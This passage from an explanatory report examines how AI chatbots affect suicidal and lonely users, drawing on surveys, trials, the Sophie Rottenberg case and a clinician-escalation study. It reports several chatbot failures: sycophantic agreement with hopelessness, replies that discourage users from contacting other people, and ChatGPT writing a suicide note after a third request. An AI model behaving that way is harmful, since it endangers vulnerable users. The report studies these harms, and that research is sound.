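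Regular use may also change whom people want to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Neither changed much among people assigned impersonal topics. These are stated preferences, and the trial did not measure whether participants contacted their friends less.

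In that trial, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer were also lonelier and socialized less, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). The effects were small. Participants could choose to talk for longer, so loneliness may have caused the longer conversations.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found some evidence that loneliness and social chatbot use each predict the other. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for social purposes, and people who increased their use later felt more isolated. But they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use did not predict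 a significant fall in connection.

The results may be better for people with very little company. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. However, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomized trials with 190 participants and could not establish a benefit. The estimated reduction in loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23.

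Few studies have tracked suicidal ideation itself. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes one that compared Reddit users' posts before and after they joined discussions of the companion app Replika. The share of posts that a classifier labeled as suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more than in three matched groups of other Reddit users. The matching used people's earlier posts, so a bereavement or breakup could still have led people both to Replika and to more suicidal posts.

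By contrast, 30 people in an earlier survey of Replika users volunteered that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide, 404 Media reported. The researchers recruited from a list of the app's users, who were probably more satisfied with it than people who had quit. Both results could be true, since an app could help someone through a bad night and still leave them more isolated a year later.

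### A listener nobody can tire

Varadarajan and colleagues come closest to studying burdensomeness among people at risk. Their November 2026 survey of 202 American adults drew its questions from Reddit posts about using AI for support. Of the participants, 51.5 percent reported suicidal ideation in the past year, and 71.3 percent were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

Of the 202 people, 62.4 percent had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry someone. This was also the most common main reason, chosen by 17.8 percent. Only 40.1 percent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many of those who didn't want to burden someone apparently had a person they could have told. Fewer, 30.7 percent, said they couldn't afford professional help.

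Someone who believes they are a burden can talk to a chatbot without worrying about the listener, which may be a relief. But they also don't find out how a friend would have reacted. Van Orden and colleagues think this belief is nearly always mistaken, and Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help. If a person takes every worry to a chatbot, the belief may survive because nothing contradicts it.

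This is still a hypothesis, since the survey didn't measure perceived burdensomeness or follow anyone over time. A study of 39,761 Canadian students, described by the University of Ottawa, found that those who used AI for emotional support or personal advice were more likely to doubt that they mattered to others, but that doubt may be why they turned to AI.

About 75 percent of people in the survey found the support they got helpful often or very often, and 3 percent found it harmful that often. People with past-year ideation reported about the same benefits as everyone else but more drawbacks. The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations.

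| What people reported | Difference (Cohen's d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-facilitating behavior by the chatbot | 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.86 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.74 |
| Harmful or destabilizing experiences | 0.42 | 0.13 to 0.72 |
| Attachment to the chatbot | 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.64 |

Harm-facilitating behavior meant encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. Fifty-four percent of participants had experienced at least one of these, including 19 of the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year. People who used chatbots more often for support did not report significantly more of this behavior, so heavier use doesn't explain the pattern. Perhaps conversations about suicide give a chatbot more chances to respond badly, or people in distress remember bad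 replies better.

The sample limits how far these figures apply. Participants chose to join through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The survey excluded anyone who had never tried a chatbot for support, and it couldn't include anyone who had died. Participants described up to a year of conversations from memory, without separating one chatbot from another. The survey also offered more interpersonal reasons for using AI than practical ones, which may have made burden look more important relative to cost.

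A chatbot may be able to encourage contact with other people instead of replacing it. Survey participants whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis help had no detectable association with contacting a professional (1.09, 0.66 to 1.86). The survey can't show that the suggestions caused the contact, but helping Joan write to Carol looks at least as useful as repeating a phone number.

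### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, the woman in the NPR report, had people to turn to but confided only in the chatbot. She moved in with her parents in the fall of 2024 as her mental health declined. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide in February 2025.

Months later, Rottenberg's best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had used it for recipes and cover letters, and also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help, a safety plan and the 988 line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the long lists were easy to ignore.

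Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests but not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have asked about the suicidal thoughts first, including when they had come that day and what had happened just before. She also saw shame in Rottenberg's messages, which the chatbot did not recognize or question. She thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. The tracking procedure in the previous section includes asking for that reason.

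Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have told someone more. The conversations can't show whether that is true, but all the chatbot's advice to seek help stayed in them, where nobody who could have helped would see it.

### Agreement that nothing will improve

A person who says that nothing will ever get better may be looking for understanding, but a chatbot trained to please can easily agree with them instead. If the three-step theory is right, agreeing could do more harm than most other mistakes. Companion apps often agreed with hopeless statements in the simulated conversations described earlier.

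The studies here didn't test whether such replies make people more hopeless. The nearest evidence is about sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 73.8 percent of participants had experienced it, and it correlated with bad outcomes after conversations (0.39) more strongly than any other chatbot behavior. Generic or repetitive replies had a nearly equal correlation (0.37). Someone who asks for help five times and gets the same answer might reasonably conclude that no help exists.

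Participants instead rated honesty about uncertainty as the most important quality in a supportive reply, and respectful disagreement as more important than warmth. Helping them organize their thoughts was the behavior that correlated most strongly with delaying action on suicidal or self-harm urges (0.39), although only 98 people answered that question.

Chatbots can improve mood in some settings. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026), a randomized trial of distressed university students, reports that using a conversational agent was associated with less depression and anxiety and greater life satisfaction. Hopelessness may have eased too, but a fall in depression doesn't establish that. The students may also differ a good deal from someone in a suicidal crisis.

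### Help that feels like a trap

O'Connor's model implies that a rescue can harm a person if it takes away their last sense of control. Someone who already feels trapped may experience an unwanted call, a police visit or a hospital admission as another thing they can't escape. One woman in the survey was afraid to tell a professional because nobody else could look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. A forced admission would have made her situation at home worse.

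Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a user who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to act. Three gave crisis resources or handed the user to a human, and three continued the conversation. The preference score was the average rank of the replies that continued the conversation minus the average rank of the other three. It could range from −3 to +3, and a positive score meant a preference for resources or a handoff.

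The average was +1.30 among people without past-year ideation, +0.54 among those with ideation, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The people most likely to need escalation therefore wanted it least, although their near-zero average means they ranked the two kinds of reply about equally. The whole sample was split on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last. Participants were responding to an imagined disclosure, and people may want something different during a crisis, or be glad afterward of help they would have refused.

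Users might also feel trapped by the chatbot itself. Some survey participants found it hard to stop using one, including one who was distressed about needing it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23 percent of participants became sadder over the month about parting from the chatbot, while liking it less. These experiences are far milder than entrapment as O'Connor defines it, but they are a reason not to judge a chatbot by how often suicidal users come back.

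### Information that makes an attempt easier

Practical capability is the construct a chatbot could change most directly, because part of it is knowledge. A chatbot that gives a suicidal person harmful information may remove an obstacle to an attempt when the risk is highest. Withholding that information and helping the person move anything dangerous at home out of easy reach may delay an attempt. Suicidal thoughts often change within hours, so even a short delay could matter. This is a good reason to withhold the information even though the person may find it elsewhere.

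According to NPR, most companies have tightened their safeguards in the past year so that chatbots no longer give such advice. Chatbots also have to keep refusing when a user repeats a request. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for Rottenberg, then wrote one when she asked a third time. A note doesn't give someone practical capability, but a chatbot that gives in to repeated requests would also break a rule against sharing harmful information.

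A bare refusal can also do harm, because a person who has just revealed that they are in danger may take it as the end of the conversation. The chatbot can decline to give the information and still ask what has happened tonight.

### What happens when the alarm goes off

The best recent evidence on the downsides of intervening comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of the wellness chatbot Sona by employees of its maker. In the second phase, 650 American adults with at least mild depression or anxiety used Sona for 30 days. The system alerted a team of clinicians if someone reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire, or if a language model detected signs of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm in a conversation.

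Of the 284 alerts about 172 people, 234 came from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations. Clinicians first tried to contact people after an average of 11.5 minutes, but reached only 42 percent of them. They completed 71 assessments.

| Result of the assessment | Number |
|---|---|
| No recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt | 30 |
| Recent thoughts or a past attempt, but no thoughts of suicide at that moment | 40 |
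| Thoughts of suicide at that moment | 1 |

Most of the 71 alarms were useful as a reason for a clinician to ask questions, since 41 turned up something relevant and 15 people made safety plans. Only 1 justified sending emergency help, so by that standard almost all were false alarms. Some of the 30 negative results may also be false denials.

The one person with current suicidal thoughts had set off an alert a month earlier, when nobody could reach them. This time they answered text messages and described concrete plans, but declined to make a safety plan, and their emergency contact didn't respond. The clinician called the county crisis service, which arranged for the police to visit. The person told the police they didn't intend to die and stayed at home. The visit may have protected them, frightened them or both, but the study can't show which.

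On a separate set of test conversations, the detector found all 58 with active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 others. But those 309 did not include conversations with weaker warning signs, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a smaller trial of another chatbot, in which 8 percent of participants set off an alert and reviewers decided that none of them needed a call.

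### Privacy and the people who stop talking

A dated record of someone's worst thoughts is sensitive even if it never triggers an alert. A relative might see it on a shared computer, or a company might lose control of it. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit memory across emotionally supportive conversations because they think it deepens attachment. Such a limit would rule out much of the tracking procedure in the previous section. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations neither helped nor harmed users' emotional or social health. This weakens the argument for a limit, but it also means that any case for keeping the record has to rest on safety.

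Alerting a relative has its own risks. A person who kept quiet to avoid worrying their mother may feel like more of a burden once she gets a message. OpenAI's trusted contact feature avoids part of this problem by letting the user choose the contact in advance. But Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that users can get around it with another account, and that a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. A refusal could badly hurt someone who already feels unwanted.

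In the survey of 202 adults, 21.3 percent had turned to AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. If chatbots start to seem equally risky, some of these people may tell nobody, and that may be the most serious harm. For 16.3 percent of the sample, AI was the only support they used, and 70 percent of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Others would still have people to tell. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 adults with depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts, and chatbots scored lower than friends, family or professionals.

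### When a probable false alarm is worth acting on

Smoke alarms mostly respond to burnt toast, and people keep them because a missed fire is so much worse. The same reasoning can justify acting on a signal of suicide that is probably false. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is in immediate danger, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm of acting if they aren't. Acting is worthwhile when:

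p × B > (1 − p) × C

If 1 flagged person in 71 is in immediate danger, intervening with everyone flagged does more good than harm only if the benefit to that person exceeds 70 times the harm to each of the others. A considerate phone call could meet that standard, but a police visit needs stronger evidence of immediate danger, such as a stated intention to act soon.

The formula leaves out the people who stop disclosing. Suppose 1,000 users in serious danger would tell a chatbot about it, and a gentle response would save 5 percent of them. A forceful response would save 10 percent of those who disclose, but because users hear about it, only 400 still do. The gentle response then saves 50 people and the forceful one 40. These invented numbers show that a response can work better for each person it reaches and still save fewer lives. At these rates, the forceful response saves fewer people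 if more than half of the users stop disclosing.

Nobody knows how large that loss would be. In the first phase of the Sona study, clinicians tried and failed to reach 56 people, and 48 of them kept using the chatbot. This suggests that an attempted call doesn't drive most people away. But they may have become more careful about what they said, and they had joined a study that warned them about such calls.

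People were surprised when someone called, even with the warning. Interviewers spoke to only seven participants. Several were glad that a person had contacted them, though one felt uneasy about giving relatives' phone numbers to a stranger. Another suggested adding a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, to say that someone might call.
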